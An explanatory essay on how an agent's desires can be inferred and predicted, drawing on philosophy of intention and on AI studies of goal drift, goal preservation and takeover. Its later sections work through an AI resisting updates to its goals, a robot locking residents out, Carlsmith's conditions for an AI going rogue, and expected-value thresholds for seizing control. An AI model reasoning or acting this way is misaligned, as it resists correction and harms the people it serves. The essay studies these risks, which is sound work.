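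Disagreement among five OpenAI models is more revealing than disagreement between companies' models, because the five share a specification, while companies train their models differently. Three models judged whether the answers complied with the specification, and one of these judges, o3, was also among the five. None of the five clearly complied in 0.7% of the cases where they mostly agreed, compared with 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues trace many of these failures to principles that are ambiguous or contradict each other.

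The judges also disagreed, with any two agreeing only about 70% of the time. If one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure, the failure rate rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The increase in failures with disagreement among the models is therefore better evidence than the exact rates. All twelve models are also at least a year old. Still, a model's apparent priorities may partly reflect gaps in its rules. If a robot's specification says to protect property and to obey the owner, but not which comes first, two robots trained on it could respond differently when the owner tells them to drag the wardrobe.

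### An agent with seven weighted values

An alternative to discovering a model's priorities afterwards is to set them in advance. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe ValuePlanner, an agent that lives alone in a simulated home and decides for itself what to do. It has seven values: bodily security, security of the home, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (getting something out of everyday routines). Each has a fixed weight, and the agent's aim is to maximise

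total value = sum over all steps of (*w*₁ × gain₁ + … + *w*₇ × gain₇).

Suppose wiping the table gains 5 units of stewardship and playing a game gains 8 units of pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure values the wiping at 4 and the game at 1.6, so it wipes the table. With the weights reversed, it values the wiping at 1 and the game at 6.4, so it plays the game. An action gains less each time the agent repeats it, which discourages the agent from continuing to wipe a clean table.

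A language model proposes a list of subgoals, such as a tidy living room. A critic, also based on a language model, checks how well the list serves the weighted values, and the two revise it in up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the individual movements for each subgoal, or shows that the subgoal is impossible. After achieving a subgoal, the agent reconsiders the rest of the list.

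The researchers tested five sets of weights, each with a rested and an exhausted agent. An agent that valued achievement slept first when it was exhausted. From the same starting condition, an agent that valued pleasure relaxed, while one that valued stewardship cleaned. Overall, ValuePlanner scored 17.08 on total value, while four other designs given the same value descriptions scored 7.60 to 11.91. ValuePlanner also used about 16 types of action, compared with 7 to 11 for the other designs.

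These scores somewhat favour ValuePlanner, because a language model awarded them using the same formula that the critic tries to maximise. Without the critic, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, barely more than the best competing agent. The researchers also tried to infer each agent's priorities from its actions alone. On that measure ValuePlanner scored 0.80 and the others scored between 0.75 and 0.81, so its design got more done but did not express the assigned weights more faithfully.

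Two small human studies give the scoring some support. Thirteen people compared pairs of runs, and their judgements correlated strongly with the language model's scores. People who watched ValuePlanner's behaviour also guessed its priorities better than chance. But a language model receives the weights as guidance on what to aim for, and it may not add up the seven products when it chooses.

The agent is also alone in the home. The researchers left out power, tradition and concern for everyone, and merged kindness with obedience to rules because a lone agent has little need to distinguish them. The agent therefore never encounters the crying woman or the owner with her mementos. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose keeping each need within an acceptable range instead of maximising a total, so that an agent would stop giving someone more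 care once she had enough.

### Telling a stable desire from an effect of the prompt

Suppose an engineer finds that in written tests, a robot chooses a slow, careful route 90% of the time over one that would scratch the table. She can swap the order and labels of the options, and also make both options the careful route to see whether the robot favours a label. She can then vary the depth of the scratch. If the robot gives up two minutes to avoid a faint mark, it should give up at least as much to avoid a deep gouge. If it gives up the same amount of time however deep the scratch is, its choices are consistent, but they suggest that the damage wasn't what mattered.

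A prompt that mentions scratches may itself lead the robot to express concern about them. A better test is to give the robot an unrelated job, such as hanging a picture above a sideboard, without mentioning the sideboard. If the robot covers the sideboard, but stops doing so when it learns that the owner is about to throw the sideboard away, its behaviour depends on what it believes about the furniture and not just on the words in the prompt.

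Resisting instructions is not a reliable sign of a desire. The models in Han and colleagues' tests often failed to follow instructions, but many of their choices were no better than random. A robot with a real but moderate desire to protect the furniture should drag the table if its owner says the house is on fire, but not because "drag" comes first in the list of options. A role given in the prompt is harder to classify. The same robot might consistently protect furniture as a butler and consistently neglect it as a removal man. Its owner could predict its behaviour, but only if she knew its role.

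Evidence from inside the model could help. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity predicted its fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the information is present, but doesn't establish that the model uses it to choose. To find out, the engineer would have to change the signal for damage and see whether the robot became more or less careful in several jobs. Mini and colleagues ran a similar test when they moved the signals for cheese and the agent in the maze followed.

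## How choices and desires last or change

A person can reverse a decision even if their desires stay the same. For example, a woman wants room for a piano, but the only place for it is where her grandmother's sideboard stands. Her brother would take the sideboard, although his children would probably scratch it. On Monday she decides to let him have it and books a van for Saturday. She may cancel the van on Friday night, even if she wants the piano and the sideboard as much as she did on Monday. Desires usually change more slowly, but in ten years she may no longer mind if the sideboard gets scratched.

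### What an intention adds

Her decision adds an intention but leaves both desires in place. In Michael Bratman's theory, set out in a 1987 book, the intention settles the conflict. A person can want incompatible things but can't sensibly intend to pursue them all, so she stops looking for ways to keep the sideboard. She now has narrower problems, such as how to get it down the stairs without marking it, and she ignores options that don't fit the plan, such as spending Saturday at the beach. She doesn't reopen the question unless something new comes up, for example a burst pipe in her brother's flat.

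*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes two benefits that Bratman sees in sticking to an intention. People have limited time to think, and someone who weighed the piano against the sideboard every evening would have little time left to think about the stairs. An intention also makes her predictable, so her brother can clear a wall and she can have the piano delivered on Sunday. Most people would rather arrange dinner with someone who has promised to come than with someone who will decide on the night. Such plans can have gaps. A person may have decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics and then visit the Louvre, without having any plan for next week.

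Intentions and desires also differ in what satisfies them. Roderick Chisholm imagined a man who intends to poison his uncle and, on the way to buy the poison, accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The death satisfies the man's desire to have his uncle dead, but not his intention to poison him.

A follower of Hume could reply that an intention is just the strongest desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it. The simplest version of this view implies that people should change course as soon as another option becomes slightly better.

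### Two equally good restaurants

Cheng and colleagues tested this with a computer game on a 15-by-15 grid. Players steered a hungry character to either of two restaurants and could earn a bonus for doing it efficiently. The instructions never mentioned intentions or commitment. For comparison, a program played the same games by choosing the moves with the highest expected reward, apart from some random error.

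In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds on an open map, starting equally far from both restaurants. They knew that every step had a 10% chance of landing the character on the wrong neighbouring square. In the last round, the researchers made this error happen as soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other. The game pushed the character the opposite way, which left the other restaurant closer. Even so, 35 of the 50 players (70%) went to the restaurant they had first headed for. The program did so in none of its 50 runs. The effect size, Cramér's φ, was 0.73, on a scale where 0 means that people and the program chose alike and 1 means that their choices differed completely.

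Some of the genuinely random errors in earlier rounds had similar effects. When an error left the restaurants equally far away, players kept to the original one in 30 of 41 cases, and the program did so in 26 of 52. When an error left the original farther away, players kept to it in 12 of 14 cases, and the program in 0 of 10. Players who had taken longer to reveal a preference also stuck to it more.

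This *goal perseverance* alone is weak evidence for intentions. Richman and colleagues' hungry and thirsty mice also tended to repeat their last choice, and a reward-maximising program would stick to its plans too if changing them carried a small penalty.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Twenty students played 240 rounds on maps with barriers that formed a crossroads. One path from the crossroads led efficiently to only one restaurant, while an equally short path kept both within reach. The program was equally likely to take either path, but people favored one over the other if they had already taken a few steps.

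| Steps before the crossroads | Share choosing the path to only one restaurant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

Cheng and colleagues call this *self-binding*. The open path also led to the restaurant people had in mind, so reluctance to change plans doesn't explain why they would avoid it. The results for 0 and 1 steps hinted that people might prefer to keep their options open before they have made up their minds, but the figures were not reliably different from 50%. A repeat with 61 people online confirmed both patterns. After four steps, 64% chose the path to one restaurant, compared with 34% after no steps. When the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths left both options open, the preference disappeared (48% and 45%), which rules out the layout of the barriers as the cause.

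In the last experiment, 20 students steered a character around a map that always contained two dots to eat. Whenever they ate one, a new dot appeared. When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57% of the time (odds of 1.34 to 1). They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds instead of 405, a small to medium effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.37). When one dot was five steps farther away, players chose it 17% of the time if it was the old dot but only 4% if it was the new one (*d* = 1.07). They had apparently planned to eat the old dot next before they had eaten the previous one. Cheng and colleagues call this a *temporal leap*.

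Players probably didn't stick to their plans just to save thought, because an open grid requires little thinking. Cheng and colleagues favour the idea that people make their own actions easy to read, as if someone were watching. A program that guessed destinations from movements identified people's destinations sooner than the reward-maximiser's, and a follow-up study found that players persevered more when another person watched them. However, the experiments weren't designed to test this idea. Both restaurants also serve the same desire, to feed the character, so the players were choosing between means and had little to lose. Someone torn between a piano and an heirloom may find it much harder to stay committed.

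Children seem to develop this ability gradually. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied 50 five- and six-year-olds and found that only the six-year-olds committed to partial plans. In both age groups, children who used *proactive control* (preparing their attention in advance) more also committed more.

### Weakness of will

If the woman cancels the van because her brother's flat has flooded, she has simply changed her plan, but she may be weak-willed if she cancels it because she looks at the sideboard on Friday night and can't bear to part with it.

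In a 1970 essay, Donald Davidson described weakness of will as intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available option would be better, all things considered. This seems impossible if people want most what they judge best and do what they want most. Davidson answered that the judgement in favour of the other option is conditional. The woman thinks it better to send the sideboard, given the reasons she has considered. When she cancels the van, she acts on an unconditional judgement that keeping the sideboard is better. Acting this way is irrational, but she doesn't contradict herself. Critics doubt that this covers every case, since people sometimes seem to judge unconditionally that they are doing the wrong thing.

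Richard Holton argued in 1999 that weakness of will is instead giving up a resolution too easily. By Friday night the woman may have persuaded herself that a piano would annoy the neighbours. She then acts on her current judgement, so she isn't weak-willed in Davidson's sense, but she is in Holton's. Holton calls this change of mind *judgment shift*. Going over the arguments again may make things worse, because temptation has already biased how she weighs them.

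In Bratman's example, Ann likes a beer with dinner and a book afterwards, but can't concentrate after two beers. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book, but after the first beer she briefly prefers a second. If rationality means acting on present preferences, it isn't obvious why she should refuse the second beer.

In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) compares two accounts of how a resolution could help someone like Ann stop at one beer. Holton thinks she needs two intentions, one to stop and another not to let herself be deflected from stopping. Alida Liberman objects that whatever tempts Ann to abandon the first intention will also tempt her to abandon the second. Liberman replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, which can survive because Ann may want to be someone who carries out her plans, whatever she thinks about beer.

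Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. People who carry out their plans effectively don't keep every resolution. A runner who never departs from her training schedule, for example, is likely to get injured. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to become someone who doesn't feel it. Her objection shows that resolutions can fail, but not that they are useless, because people may keep a resolution without having to argue themselves out of temptation in the moment.

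### What self-control does to the losing desire

In *The Will*, Carruthers describes several ways an intention could last despite temptation. When a student remembers that she meant to study, her attention turns to the textbook, and attending to one thing suppresses the brain's response to competitors such as a video game. Preparing one movement likewise suppresses others. Anything that would interfere with the plan feels slightly unpleasant, which discourages her from considering it. She may also value being steadfast. These effects strengthen as the front of the brain matures through adolescence and weaken after a sleepless night.

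Carruthers thinks that much of what people call willpower is clever management of the situation. Bermúdez (2021), in *The skill of self-control*, argues that self-control is a skill of choosing and adjusting ways to do this. In his example, Tom is saving for a house when he sees a rare Burgundy on sale. Tom pictures himself opening his new front door, but that doesn't help. He then turns away, but sees more wine, so he phones his husband, who tells him sternly that they have enough wine at home.

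In the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, four- and five-year-olds could eat one marshmallow now or get two if they waited. Children who followed a suggestion to concentrate on how sweet and chewy the marshmallow was waited less than 5 minutes on average. Those who thought of it as a fluffy cloud waited 13 minutes, and those who imagined it was only a picture waited 17.

A child who thinks about clouds still wants marshmallows, but she has made the desire less active. It will probably regain its strength if she thinks about the taste again, so an observer who sees her waiting calmly shouldn't conclude that she has no desire to eat. Bermúdez adds that people who become expert at self-control use it less, because they learn to prevent the conflict. The woman, for example, could ask her brother to collect the sideboard on Tuesday while she is at work. Bermúdez's point agrees with Bruxvoort's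 conclusion, but it makes desires harder to infer, because someone who never seems tempted may lack the desire or may have arranged her life so that nothing sets it off.

### How desires fade, spread and change places

Other processes change the desire itself. Byrnes describes a child who loves sweets, eats far too many and then finds the thought of them unpleasant. He sees this as a change in what she wants, but she may instead have been mistaken about what she would enjoy, in which case a warning might have been enough. The rats that kept working for a drink until they had tried it when they weren't thirsty suggest that experience can sometimes change a desire when information can't.

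People also have desires about their own desires. In a 1971 essay, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug, but also wants to stay off it and wants to act on that second desire. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called this second addict a *wanton*. A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor might want to feel the craving so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take the drug.

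The woman might be so anxious about scratches that nobody can relax at her table, and she might want to care less. She can't do this just by deciding to, but she can put the mats away, have her brother's children to dinner every Sunday and let the anxiety wear off. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. Her wish to care less might come from a magazine article, and she could ask herself whether she wants to have that wish. The objection matters less for predicting behavior, because the wish can change what she does whether or not it reflects what she really values.

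Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that values also change as agents make them more systematic. An agent comes to treat several of its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Suppose the woman cares about her table, her books and her garden tools, and decides that what matters in each case is making well-made things last. She may then start repairing a neighbour's bench and stop worrying about a flimsy plastic chair. The broader value can also override the desires it grew out of. She might give the table to a museum, where it would last longer, although she began by wanting to look after it at home.

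She could have summed up her three desires equally well as a wish to avoid waste, or to honour the people who owned these things before her. Either would change how she treats a well-made chair that nobody can use. The engineer faced a similar problem with the robot whose training record fits five different desires, but here the agent itself chooses how to generalise. A trainer who approved of an AI's narrow values might not approve of the broad value it derived from them. Ajayi and colleagues' tests of language models give little sign so far that more capable models have more systematic values.

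A desire can also change because the concept in it changes. The woman may learn from a restorer that the dark, uneven surface of an old sideboard is part of its value and that her polishing has been stripping it off. She still wants the sideboard undamaged, but she no longer polishes it. A software update might teach a robot to distinguish the original varnish from a later coat of paint. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose basic concepts change may rewrite its goal in the new terms. But the robot's old goal doesn't settle whether scraping off the paint counts as damage, so there may be more than one faithful way to rewrite it.

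### Whether an agent will protect its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to resist changes to their goals unless their designers counteracted the tendency. Bostrom explains that an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to act on them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent anyone from altering them.

Suppose a robot wants as few scratches on the furniture as possible over the next ten years and expects to make one a year. Its makers offer an update that would make it faster but indifferent to scratches, and it would then make 20 a year. The robot judges the update by its current desire, so it counts the 190 extra scratches against the update. It gives no weight to the fact that it wouldn't mind them afterwards.

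The robot needn't feel any urge to resist. Bostrom compares its reasons to those people have for filling in a tax return, which nobody would call a drive. The argument applies only to final goals. If the robot uses mats only to protect varnish, it should readily give them up once someone invents heatproof varnish. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal may be more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself. The robot could let its owner scrap it, provided a copy with the same desire took over.

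Bostrom lists several cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its agreements, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it. It might change its goals because other people would prefer it to have different ones and it cares about their preferences. It may drop a value that uses more storage than it is ever likely to be worth, such as a robot's rule about harpsichords when the robot will never encounter one. It may also have final goals about its own goals, like Frankfurt's addict. People choose to have children knowing that they will come to love them for their own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now.

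Byrnes thinks the argument holds for desires about the distant future but not for every desire. A desire to be virtuous, for example, needn't make an agent resist change. In his experience, most people accept that their desires will change, within limits. Byrnes is happy for marriage and parenthood to change what he cares about. But nobody wants to be brainwashed, and young radicals sometimes tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative.

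Whether the robot has reason to object to an update depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants the table to be whole in ten years, an update tonight threatens that goal. If it only wants to handle furniture carefully during its current job, it has no reason to object to an update afterward. A desire to be a careful robot could mean wanting to act carefully at each moment, or wanting to bring about a future in which the robot is careful. In the second case, the original argument applies again. Byrnes's distinction is therefore sound, but designers would have to know which kind of desire they had produced, and they couldn't learn that from a description such as "careful".

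Most agents will also have desires of both kinds. One strong desire about the distant future could give the robot a reason to protect its goals, but a desire to cooperate with its owner could outweigh that reason. Even an agent concerned only with future scratches should accept the update if its makers would otherwise replace it with a clumsier machine. So many agents will have a reason to protect their goals, but the argument doesn't establish that they will act on it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, cite evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to.

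### Goal drift in language-model agents

Arike and colleagues studied the opposite problem, *goal drift*, in which an agent does not keep a goal long enough. Four language models each managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The agents then received news articles and emails from stakeholders in favour of the other goal, but no orders to change. An agent that put 80% of its money into shares that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, would have a drift score of 0.2.

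When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every model.

In a harder test, the agents had to make money first and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and even after 64 rounds its only lapse was a slight failure to sell those it already held. The other agents were also worse at selling the wrong shares than at not buying them. A robot with this weakness might stop dragging chairs when its instructions changed, but not move a hot pan it had already put down.

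Drift was not mainly caused by the length of the record between the instructions and the decision. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of what they seem to have been doing, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

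In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds with almost no drift. The researchers then had the models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to favour low emissions.

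| Model | Under pressure alone | After taking over the drifting fund | After its own instructions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Kept its goal | Drifted further | Usually kept the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept its goal | Drifted further | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Kept its goal | Recovered only partly | Switched |
| GPT-5.1 | Kept its goal | Recovered | Switched |

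When models took over after a longer test in which the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares. This resembles weakness of will in Davidson's sense, because the models correctly described what they should do but didn't fully do it. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, the models that drifted most also tended to describe their goal wrongly when asked at the end, which is closer to Holton's judgment shift.

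Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients first but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered much better there than with the fund after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. The results therefore depend heavily on the task, and they come from only ten runs per experiment with the fund and five with the emergency room.

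The direction of drift may reveal something about what training has produced. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 tasks in sequence and a rule that favoured one value over another. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule put speed before rechecking users' credentials, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and every time by the ninth task. When the rule put security first, GPT-5 mini drifted little. It also obeyed a rule to pass on personal data without anonymising it until arguments for privacy appeared in the comments, and then almost always broke it. Grok Code Fast 1 tended more to drift away from privacy.

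Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon rules that oppose values they hold strongly. That fits a conflict between an assigned goal and a desire acquired in training. But according to some of the comments, auditors had found serious violations and a new policy applied immediately. An employee who read such a notice might reasonably stop following the old rule, just as the woman would reconsider if her brother's flat flooded. The codebases were small, and all three pairs of values involved security or privacy, so the pattern may not extend to larger codebases or other values.

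These experiments changed the record the model was reading, not its network, so a new run with a clean record should start from the assigned goal again. This kind of drift is more like failing to keep to an intention than like losing a desire. Suppose a household robot takes over from a careless one, reads the other robot's log and starts dragging chairs it used to lift. If it lifts them again after the owner deletes the log, it probably still had whatever desire made it careful before. If it keeps dragging them, the owner should look for a change in the robot itself.

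## Predicting what a capable agent will do from what it wants

A woman lends her flat to a friend who doesn't want to damage the furniture. During the friend's stay, a storm breaks the skylight above an oak chest. Neither of them has faced this before, but the owner can expect her friend to move or cover the chest. She couldn't predict this from a list of her friend's past actions, such as lifting chairs and using mats, because none of them involved rain.

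The prediction also depends on the friend's beliefs, options and other desires. She has to notice the leak, know that water harms oak, be able to move or cover the chest, and have nothing more urgent to deal with, such as a child cutting himself on the broken glass. If the chest gets soaked, the owner may still have been right about her desire but mistaken about one of these other conditions.

### Many desires for the same behaviour

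Working backwards from behaviour to desire is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into what it wants and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. (They call what it wants a reward function, though it isn't a training signal.) Suppose an observer knew what the friend would do in every possible situation. At least four descriptions would fit:

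| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Undamaged furniture | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Damaged furniture | Backwards, so that she picks the plans she ought to avoid |
| Nothing | By a fixed list of responses that ignores what she wants |
| To do whatever she is doing at each moment | Perfectly, but only one step ahead |

Watching her for longer can't distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same actions in every situation. Any desire will fit her behavior if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner.

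Simplicity is little help in choosing between these descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description. The second description is hardly longer than the first, since it only reverses both the desire and the planning. The third and fourth are close to the shortest possible, because a program can work out the behaviour from whichever description is shortest and then needs only a few more lines to turn it into a fixed list or a desire to do exactly those things.

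They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible description is longer than these because it has to specify every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description's length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one that makes the sensible description the shortest.

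The four descriptions make the same predictions as long as the friend keeps planning in the same way. If she got better at planning, she would protect the furniture more reliably if she wants it undamaged, but would start breaking it if she wants it damaged and has been planning backwards. So the ambiguity matters most when someone uses an agent's behaviour to predict what a more capable version of it would do. It also matters to anyone trying to help her, because without further assumptions, we can't rule out that a machine acting on its best guess about her desires will incur a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

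People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions that don't come from observation alone. One such assumption might be that a person who winces after scratching a table didn't mean to scratch it.

Another reply is that nobody needs a formal definition of wanting. A new factory worker learns from enough examples which noises and loose belts her colleagues count as faults, and a machine could learn what people count as wanting in the same way. This could work well for ordinary human desires, but the people who label the examples would supply the assumptions, and their labels might be a poor guide to an agent very unlike them.

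Experiments help if they change the agent's planning or internal signals, not just its situation. Giving someone a steel worktop, the earlier test for habit, only adds another situation to a record that Armstrong and Mindermann already assume is complete. But an engineer can give a robot more time to search for plans. If it then damages the furniture less, it probably isn't planning backwards. She can also change a signal inside the robot that seems to represent damage, as Mini and colleagues did with the signals for cheese. She still has to assume that the extra time improved the planning without changing the desire, or that the signal is part of a desire, but these assumptions are much weaker than assuming the robot is rational.

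### The residents who get locked out

A household robot wants as few scratches on the furniture as possible over the next year, and gives no weight to the freedom of the people who live there. They cause most of the scratches. If the robot merely handles the furniture carefully, there will be 12. If it also persuades the residents to use mats, there will be 6. If it locks them out, there will be none. But if they get back in, they will switch it off and there will be 20. When *p* is the chance that locking them out works,

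expected scratches = 20 × (1 − *p*).

At a *p* of 0.1, locking them out leads to 18 expected scratches, so the robot hands out mats. At 0.95, it leads to only 1, so the robot changes the locks. The robot switches from mats to locks at 0.7. Its desire is the same throughout, and an owner who had watched it hand out mats for two years would have had no sign that it would change the locks. An even less capable robot might never have thought of changing them.

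The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes four features of an agent's motives that affect whether it goes rogue, meaning it acts against the people it is supposed to serve. *Satisfaction* is how happy the agent is with its best non-rogue option. *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt, and *ambition* is how much it wants the power that success would bring. *Inhibition* is how averse it is to the rogue action itself. Each feature affects when the robot would lock the residents out.

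| Change to the example | Robot locks them out if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| More satisfaction: mats would leave only 1 scratch | 0.95 |
| More failure aversion: failing is as bad as 60 scratches | 0.9 |
| More ambition: control of the flat is worth avoiding 4 scratches | 0.58 |
| More inhibition: locking people out is as bad as 10 scratches | Never |

Only inhibition protects the residents from a robot that is certain to succeed. In this example, any aversion worth more than 6 scratches is enough, and so is a constraint against locking people out.

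Neither covers everything the robot might think of. It could turn off the heating in winter so that the residents mostly stayed with relatives, leaving perhaps 2 scratches a year. If it objects only to locking people out, it will prefer this to the mats. Carlsmith mentions the general worry that an agent will find the nearest strategy its other motives don't block.

A broader desire would reverse both choices. If the robot wanted the furniture undamaged *so that* the residents could use it, it would reject any plan that leaves the chairs empty. It could instead want the residents to agree to anything that affects how they live in the flat. What that desire rules out depends on what the robot counts as agreement, since a robot that could talk anyone into anything would easily get them to say yes.

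### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom argues against assuming that a robot clever enough to take over a flat would also know better than to do so. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

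He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire gives the thesis some support, but the thesis doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them.

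Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still plan brilliantly, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what he will do. Similarly, there might be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a machine could plan superbly without fully understanding them.

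Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so we can't use it to predict which ones training is likely to produce. Carlsmith points out that language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't shape human desires directly around reproductive fitness in this way, because until recently people had no concept of it. But a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Under Bostrom's thesis, we can't infer from a robot's intelligence alone that it will care about the residents.

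### Means that suit many goals

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a highly intelligent agent will do. An observer may know what goals its designers wanted it to have, and have reason to think they succeeded. If the agent was copied from a person's brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Or the observer may know of means that would be useful for almost any goal. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that such means exist, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

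Continuing to exist is one of these means. Suppose one robot wants the furniture intact next year, another wants the plants watered, and a third wants the residents to be happy. Even if a robot places no value on its own survival, it has a reason to avoid being scrapped, because it can do more for its goal if it still exists. Many agents have a similar reason to preserve their present goals. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons, so these predictions should become more reliable as agents become more capable, even though their detailed plans become harder to foresee.

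Like the argument for preserving goals, the argument for survival applies only to goals that extend into the future, not to one such as getting a single sofa through a door. An agent whose desires are easily satisfied also has less to gain from extreme measures, but this depends on what satisfies them. A robot that wants to be as certain as possible that one table stays whole can always try to raise the chance from 99% to 99.9%, and guarding the door might do that.

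Some agents may have no single fixed goal for these means to serve. Chawla and colleagues' models, for example, behaved as if each answer came from one of several rankings. A robot that cares about furniture on Monday and plants on Tuesday may do nothing on Monday to make sure the plants get watered on Tuesday. This weakens the case for convergence but doesn't remove it, because the robot needs a charged battery to act on either desire. A robot that understood how its desires alternated might also prepare for the next one.

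### What the word "want" takes for granted

When people hear that somebody deeply wants her furniture undamaged, they also expect her to use new knowledge to protect it, to interpret "undamaged" sensibly, and to keep wanting this as she learns and changes. They don't expect her to protect it in a way that defeats the point of having furniture, or to pretend for years and then do something else at the last minute.

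Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, warned in 2023 that these features need not occur together in other minds. Someone may see a machine behave in a way that would show a desire in a person, call it wanting, and then draw conclusions that would hold only for a person. The robot that changes the locks does use new knowledge to protect the furniture, but it lacks the human sense of when protection has gone too far.

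Human wants also differ in how many kinds of means they involve. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of wanting to win a chess game. One player looks only for the best moves, while another might bribe or sedate his opponent or hack the computer that records the result. If a robot's furniture desire is like the first player's, it affects how the robot carries a table but never leads it to think about the locks. An owner couldn't tell the two kinds of desire apart by watching a hundred careful jobs if the robot had no chance to use any other means. She would learn more by testing the features separately. For instance, she could check whether the robot gives up a very effective way to prevent scratches when it would make the flat unpleasant to live in.

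### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Some of the desires that training might produce by mistake would be easy to satisfy. One of the five possibilities that fitted the furniture robot's training record was that it wanted only to avoid the penalty. If that turned out to be true, its makers could easily satisfy it by promising it a perfect score. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying such desires in AI systems as long as their developers don't catch them undermining human control.

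In this argument, such desires are like hunger. Wanting food doesn't make someone a bad person, but almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies give people honest ways to get food. An AI that needs a high score and can get it only by hiding its mistakes is in a similar position. Punishing the AI whenever developers catch it may select for versions that hide their mistakes better. An AI that is sure of its score could give more attention to its other motives, including any wish to be helpful. That would be especially valuable in work that is hard to check, such as safety research.

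Redwood Research suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever it most wants among the things they can cheaply provide. They would adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that payment whenever it appears to cooperate.

Suppose the AI values what it most wants at 100 and getting nothing at 0. The guaranteed payment is then worth 99. If the AI is 90% sure that the developers will pay, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. Trying to seize control, which would bring it the full 100 if it succeeded, is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 89.1%. If the AI is only 50% sure that the developers will pay, that threshold falls to 49.5%. The developers therefore have to keep their promises during the experiments too.

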